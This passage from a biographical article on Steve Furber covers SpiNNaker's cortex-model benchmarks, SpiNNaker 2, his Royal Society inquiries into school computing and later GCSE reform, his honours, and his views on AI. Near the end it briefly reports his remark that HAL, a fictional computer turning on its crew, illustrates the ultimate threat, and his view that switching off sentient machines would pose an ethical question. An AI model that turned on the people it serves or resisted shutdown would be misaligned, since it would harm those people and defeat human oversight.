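The best-documented test of SpiNNaker uses a model of about one square millimetre of the cortex, the outer layer of the brain. Researchers at Jülich in Germany developed the model, which has 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses. On the first attempt, in 2018, SpiNNaker ran 20 times slower than real time. A conventional supercomputer ran the model three times slower than real time, and a graphics processor (GPU) ran it about two times slower.

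Each SpiNNaker core had been updating neurons and handling all the spikes sent to them. Giving a core fewer neurons hardly helped, because almost as many spikes still arrived. Rhodes and colleagues had some cores update neurons and others handle incoming spikes. SpiNNaker then simulated ten seconds of activity in ten seconds, the first time any machine had run this model in real time. It used about 0.6 microjoules for each spike arriving at a synapse, roughly a tenth of what the supercomputer used and similar to GPUs.

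To keep up, the cores discarded any spikes they had not processed by the end of a time step, which lasted a tenth of a millisecond in this test. This lost between 0.8 and 3 per cent of the synaptic events, depending on how the researchers supplied the background input. They checked the version with the smaller loss in detail, and its firing patterns still closely matched those from the supercomputer. Furber and his colleagues were testing their own machine, but they used somebody else's model and compared the results with an independent simulation.

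Other machines have since overtaken SpiNNaker. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025), a review Furber co-wrote, compares results on the same model. The table shows SpiNNaker beside some of its fastest and most economical rivals. FPGAs are chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

| Hardware | Year | Seconds to simulate one second | Microjoules per synaptic event |
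|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 2019 | 1 | 0.6 |
| One server with two AMD processors | 2022 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| One Nvidia RTX 4090 GPU | 2023 | 0.27 | 0.074 |
| 35 FPGAs (neuroAIx) | 2023 | 0.05 | 0.048 |

A single graphics card is now nearly four times as fast as SpiNNaker on this test and uses about an eighth of the energy. But SpiNNaker did very well for its age. Its chips were made with a much older manufacturing process, with features nominally 130 nanometres across, compared with 5 for the graphics card. Projecting from past trends, Senk and colleagues calculate that the same design on a modern process would outperform recent graphics cards.

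The test also suits GPUs because the whole model fits on one. Rhodes and colleagues expected SpiNNaker to keep running in real time as models grew. A model of 32 visual areas of the macaque brain would be a good test of that claim, since the conventional systems that have run it are still far from real time.

### A billion neurons or 200 million

When Manchester switched on the full machine in November 2018, Tyson (2018) reported in *World's largest supercomputer 'brain' powered up in Manchester* that it could model a billion neurons in real time. An older University of Manchester page on Furber makes the same claim and puts this at about 1 per cent of the human brain. The university now gives 200 million neurons, "a fraction of 1%", without explaining the change.

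A billion neurons would be about 1,000 per core, and 200 million about 200. The cortex test simulated only about 13 for each core in use. Rhodes and colleagues explain that the model had ten times as many synapses per neuron as the designers had planned for, and time steps a tenth as long. The full machine would hold 11 to 15 million neurons at the densities they achieved, 192 to 256 neurons per chip. The original figure of a billion was probably based on much simpler networks than neuroscientists wanted to run.

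### What neuroscience got from it

Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council paid for designing and building SpiNNaker. From 2013 the Human Brain Project, a ten-year European research programme, supported its software and gave researchers access to the machine over the internet. Furber stayed on past 70 to work on the project until its end, and retired the day it finished, at the end of September 2023.

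Shortly before he retired, Furber told Gazettabyte that SpiNNaker had the potential to produce radical new insights into the brain but had not yet done so, "which is a bit disappointing for me". He told cdyf.me that its contribution to brain science had been modest. One reason is that nobody knows how the cortex represents information. Researchers can check whether a model produces realistic patterns of spikes, but they cannot tell what the spikes mean, even with a faster computer.

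SpiNNaker gave other groups a reliable machine on which to test their ideas, including new theories of how brains learn. It kept running during the pandemic, when nobody could enter the building. The University of Manchester says it has also lent or sold about 100 smaller SpiNNaker machines to laboratories around the world. The university estimates that the work stimulated industry-funded projects worth €60 million, some involving BMW and Bosch.

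### SpiNNaker 2

Furber's group developed SpiNNaker 2 with Christian Mayr's team at Dresden University of Technology, which had more expertise in industrial chip design. The chip has 152 cores and is made with a 22-nanometre process. It has more processing power than a 48-chip board of the original. Each core can adjust its voltage and speed to the amount of work arriving, even from one time step to the next. The chip also has circuits for the matrix arithmetic used in conventional AI, so it can run more than brain models.

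SpiNNaker 2 has error-correcting memory throughout, an improvement prompted by memory errors in the full-size SpiNNaker machine. That machine contains about ten square metres of silicon, enough to make it what Furber calls a "pretty good radiation detector", and a stray particle can change a value in memory. The team had expected such errors in the separate memory chips but has never seen them there. They occur in the memory on the SpiNNaker chips themselves, two or three times an hour across the whole machine. A single chip would have one every two or three years, so the problem would have been easy to miss on a small system.

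The large Dresden machine began operating in April 2025, with 35,000 chips and more than five million cores, according to TU Dresden's *Milestone for energy-efficient AI systems* (2025). The state of Saxony and the European Regional Development Fund helped to pay for it. eeNews Europe's *World’s largest neuromorphic supercomputer aims at 10bn neurons* reports that the machine is half the size of the planned system and can hold up to five billion neurons. That figure again assumes nearly 1,000 neurons per core, so detailed models may well have far fewer neurons. TU Dresden's *Dresden Science Night 2026* (2026) invited the public to see the machine in June 2026.

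A cooling failure brought down the Manchester SpiNNaker machine in 2025, according to DatacenterDynamics' *University of Manchester's neuromorphic computer SpiNNaker brought down by cooling failure* (May 2025).

SpiNNcloud, a company that the Dresden researchers founded in 2021, sells SpiNNaker 2 systems. SpiNNcloud (2025) announced that its customers include Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, which uses its machine for national security research. In October 2026 the company changed its name to Sparxity. Peddie (2026) reports in *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich* that the company has installed a system with 656,640 cores at Jülich, the centre that supplied the cortex model. The company says it has 30 customers and has raised $90 million (Peddie, 2026, *Sparxity sells brain-inspired sparse AI systems*). It now markets the chip mainly as a way to run AI models with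 less unnecessary computation.

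## Computing in schools, honours and public statements on AI

While his group was building SpiNNaker, Furber chaired the advisory groups for two inquiries by the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, into how schools taught computing. The first helped make the case for a new school subject, and the second, five years later, found that many schools were struggling to teach it.

### "ICT is boring"

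At the turn of the century the government put computing into England's national curriculum as ICT (information and communications technology), because businesses wanted people who could use computers. Ten years later teachers, universities and employers were complaining about the subject, and the Royal Society began its first inquiry in August 2010. It took 18 months and had the support of 24 organisations, including Google, Microsoft Research and several universities.

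The Royal Society's *Shut down or restart?* (2012) called the teaching in many schools "highly unsatisfactory". Many pupils learned nothing beyond basic skills such as using a word processor. In his introduction Furber wrote that the inquiry had found some "sparkling" teachers, but also a widespread view among pupils that "ICT is boring".

Only 35 per cent of ICT teachers in England had a relevant qualification, compared with 74 per cent of maths teachers and 88 per cent of biology teachers, according to the Royal Society's *Lack of specialist ICT teachers must be addressed by Department for Education* (2012). Pupils told the inquiry that they often knew more than their teachers. The number of students passing A-level computing, taken at 18, had fallen by 60 per cent since 2003, and passes in GCSE ICT, taken at 16, were down by 57 per cent. The GCSE figure probably exaggerates the loss of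 interest, because many more pupils were taking vocational ICT qualifications.

The report described a cycle in which teachers without specialist knowledge taught ICT as basic skills, so pupils and head teachers saw it as a low-level subject. Few pupils then went on to study computing after 16, so few people later had the knowledge to teach it.

### Three subjects under one name

Part of the trouble was the word "ICT", which had at least five meanings in schools. The report recommended dropping it and dividing the subject into three:

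- **Digital literacy** is the general ability to use computers.
- **Information technology** is the use of computers in industry, commerce and the arts, including the design of systems to suit the people who use them.
- **Computer science** is the academic discipline, which covers algorithms, data structures and programming languages.

For example, a pupil who can fill in a spreadsheet is digitally literate. Planning a stock-control system for a shop is information technology, and working out why one method of sorting a list is faster than another is computer science. The report compared digital literacy to reading and writing, information technology to English literature, and computer science to English language.

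The report made 11 recommendations. Schools should teach digital literacy to everyone from 5 to 14 and let all pupils try some programming, starting in primary school. From 14, pupils should be able to take GCSEs in computer science and information technology. The government should set targets for recruiting specialist teachers, offer bursaries to attract them and guarantee minimum training for those already in post. Because specialists were scarce, the report advised making only digital literacy compulsory at first.

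The government was already considering reform. Michael Gove, the education secretary, gave a speech on the subject in the week the report came out (Crick, 2012, *Shut down or restart?*), and his department was starting a consultation on withdrawing the existing ICT programme. The innovation charity Nesta had published its own report, *Next Gen.*, the year before. The changes that followed were therefore not all due to Furber's inquiry, though it may have influenced ministers before it published anything. Schools began teaching a GCSE in computer science, and in 2014 a new subject, computing, replaced ICT in the national curriculum.

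### After the reboot

In January 2016, Furber said in Oxford University Press' *Conversations in computing* that the necessary changes were in place and would take a little while to filter through. His second inquiry, *After the reboot*, reached a gloomier conclusion in November 2017. Google and Microsoft paid for the research, which combined a survey of computing teachers, meetings with them around the country and an analysis of government data.

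According to the Royal Society's *Invest tenfold in computing in schools to prepare students for digital world* (2017), 2,703 of England's 5,135 schools did not offer GCSE computer science. These schools, just over half of the total, had only about 30 per cent of the pupils, so they must have been smaller than average. Even at schools that offered the GCSE, most pupils did not take it. Only 11 per cent of the year group did, and one in five of those were girls.

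Recruiting and training teachers was still the main problem. Between 2012 and 2017 the government recruited only 68 per cent of the trainee computing teachers it wanted. One in four of the secondary teachers in the survey had done no training to improve their knowledge of computing. Teachers of other subjects could choose from 93 courses to convert to maths and 65 to convert to physics, but there were none for computing.

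Furber said teachers felt the government had introduced the new subject too quickly and given them too little money and help to teach it. To avoid this risk, his first report had advised waiting for enough specialists before making computer science compulsory, but the 2014 curriculum included all three parts of the subject from the start.

The Royal Society asked for £60 million over five years to train 8,000 secondary teachers, or £7,500 per teacher. The government was then spending £1.2 million a year. In the Budget later that month, it promised £84 million for computing education, including training for about 8,000 teachers. The matching number of teachers suggests that the inquiry had some influence, though ministers would have been planning the Budget before the report came out.

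### A GCSE that was too narrow

Researchers at the University of Roehampton criticised the reform on different grounds, warning in 2018 that it was faltering and that fewer children were learning digital skills. According to TeachingTimes' summary, *The Roehampton Annual Computing Education Report*, pupils and schools were finding computer science very hard. ICT, the easier alternative, was about to disappear as an exam subject. Furber's first report had proposed two GCSEs, and schools were keeping only one.

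The Curriculum and Assessment Review, which Becky Francis led for the government, examined the results in November 2025. The share of pupils taking GCSE computer science had risen from 3 per cent in 2013/14 to 13 per cent in 2024/25, but had stopped growing. Over a similar period the share taking a vocational award in ICT fell from 27 per cent to 3 per cent, mainly because the government stopped counting one popular qualification in school league tables. Overall, fewer pupils were leaving school with any computing qualification.

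The review also found that the GCSE put girls off. Twenty per cent of boys took it, compared with 6 per cent of girls. Before the pandemic, pupils on average scored 0.72 of a grade lower in computer science than in their other subjects, and girls scored 1.11 lower. Furber had admitted in 2016 that he did not understand why so few girls chose computing. Universities had tried many things, he said, and "nothing has really made much difference".

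Teachers were better qualified than before. Of those teaching computer science to 14- to 16-year-olds, 84 per cent now had a relevant qualification, as did 66 per cent of those teaching younger secondary pupils. The comparison with the 35 per cent in the 2012 report is only rough, because that figure covered all ICT teachers. But schools had also cut the time they gave the subject, from 5 per cent of teaching time for 14- to 16-year-olds in 2011/12 to 2 per cent in 2024/25. In a poll for the review, about 80 per cent of teachers in council-maintained schools said that only pupils taking the GCSE studied computing at that age, although the law required those schools to teach it to everyone.

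The review proposed replacing GCSE computer science with a broader GCSE in computing. The new course would keep a foundation of computer science and add more on using and creating technology, including AI. The government agreed. Its consultation on the content runs from 30 November 2026 to 7 February 2027, according to the Department for Education's *Education for all* (2026). The exam regulator, Ofqual, proposes in *Part 2* (2026) to assess the course entirely by exams lasting three and a half hours in total, with pupils showing their practical skills on screen. Schools would start teaching it in September 2029.

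In one respect this reverses the 2012 advice of Furber's inquiry, which recommended splitting the subject because, under a single broad heading, schools could choose to teach only the easiest parts. The new GCSE will recombine the parts, so it could have the same weakness unless the syllabus states precisely what pupils must learn. The review did recommend more detail in the curriculum, which for 14- to 16-year-olds consists of three bullet points.

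Meanwhile, fewer pupils are taking the existing computing GCSE. Kenney (2026) reports in *GCSE computing entries drop by 10,000 in two years* that the decline began after 2024. The head of one exam board thinks AI may be discouraging pupils, according to Tes' *AI may repel students from taking GCSE computing, exam board boss warns* (2026).

### Advising Parliament and judging research

In 2002 Furber was specialist adviser to a House of Lords committee inquiry into microprocessors, which produced the report *Chips for Everything*. He also chaired the computer science panel in the UK's 2014 Research Excellence Framework, which grades university research and helps to determine each university's public funding. These appointments show that Parliament and the universities trusted his judgement, but whole committees produced the report and the grades.

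### What his peers credited

The Royal Academy of Engineering elected Furber a fellow in 1999, and the Royal Society elected him in 2002 for his work on the ARM's hardware and on clockless design. He became a CBE in 2008 "for services to computer science" and a laureate of Finland's Millennium Technology Prize in 2010.

The first ARM chip ran in 1985, but in 1990 the design still looked to Acorn like an expense it could not afford. Furber's first major honour came 14 years after the chip first ran, when Arm was already a successful public company. Some of the citations refer directly to commercial success. His 2003 Silver Medal from the Royal Academy of Engineering was for a personal contribution "which has led to market exploitation", according to his University of Manchester page. In 2016 the Royal Society gave him and Wilson its Mullard Award for their work on "the most successful embedded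 processor architecture in the world". Embedded processors are the ones inside other devices. Engineers on the committees were well placed to judge the design, but they did so after others had made it a success.

The honours are better evidence of how his peers divided the credit. The Royal Society's profile calls Furber "the original designer of the ARM processor", which is too generous, and the award citation on the same page also names Wilson. The US National Academy of Engineering awarded the 2022 Charles Stark Draper Prize to Patterson and Hennessy, who had developed RISC in California, and to Wilson and Furber, who had used it in the ARM. Furber told cdyf.me that the ARM's use of RISC was a rare case of a British company commercialising American academic research, when it usually happens the other way round.

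### Machines and natural intelligence

Furber has mostly talked about AI in interviews about SpiNNaker, and his views follow from his reasons for building it. In the January 2016 interview he said that "true AI" had been difficult because "we've not quite worked out how natural intelligence works". A baby soon learns to recognise its mother, he said, whereas programming a computer to recognise a particular face was possible but extremely hard. He said that if researchers understood how people do it, they would be much better placed to build machines that could.

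He made a similar argument a few years later in *SpiNNaker 2*, an undated Arm podcast probably from 2021 or 2022. He said the systems people called AI were machine learning, a sophisticated kind of pattern matching. No machine had convincingly passed Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a computer tries to pass for a person in a written conversation. Furber thought our understanding of the brain lacked "a fundamental piece" connected with self-awareness. He wondered whether consciousness simply emerges from a complex enough system of spiking neurons or whether explaining it would need new science.

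AI has since advanced a long way. Phones recognise their owners' faces, and language models have passed versions of Turing's test. Developers built these systems by training large artificial neural networks, which borrow only loosely from biology, on huge amounts of data, without first working out how the brain does these things. Furber was therefore wrong if he meant that machines could not do such things until scientists understood natural intelligence. His more cautious claim, that understanding the brain would help, could still be true.

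### Ethics, energy and HAL

In 2016 the interviewer also asked about the ethics of AI. Furber replied that if machines became sentient, switching them off would raise an ethical question. He thought sentient machines were "a very long way" off and that practical problems would come first, such as deciding who is responsible when a driverless car crashes. The answer may depend on whether a software bug or a person interfering with the car caused it. He put cybersecurity high on the list of challenges for the computer industry, but said that protection should be in proportion to the risk, just as a bank needs a vault while most homes make do with a front door that would give way to "a few decent kicks".

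By 2023 he was more concerned with energy. He told Gazettabyte that mainstream AI had made huge advances "but at huge cost", since training a leading model took weeks and a vast amount of power. He saw a consensus emerging that neuromorphic computing and mainstream AI would eventually converge. Neuromorphic machines might run some large AI applications on much less power because they work only when a spike arrives, and most of the network is quiet at any moment. A conventional neural network typically computes throughout the network all the time.

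Furber called it "still an open question" whether such machines would affect mainstream AI. His caution seems right, because SpiNNaker's record is mixed and a recent graphics card has run the cortex model using far less energy than SpiNNaker. SpiNNaker 2 can run conventional AI as well as brain models, so its design begins to bring the two approaches together. In the podcast, Furber said the technology still needed a "killer application".

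He has said much less about AI as a danger. In an October 2023 interview with cdyf.me, he named *2001: A Space Odyssey* as a favourite film, mainly for its music and realistic spacecraft. When the interviewer mentioned its AI themes, Furber replied that HAL, the ship's computer that turns on its crew, had not been bettered "as an illustration of the ultimate threat", then returned to discussing the film. The remark suggests that he took the idea seriously, but it doesn't show how likely he thought it was or what he would do about it. Later in the interview, he told students that there were plenty of opportunities to work in AI.
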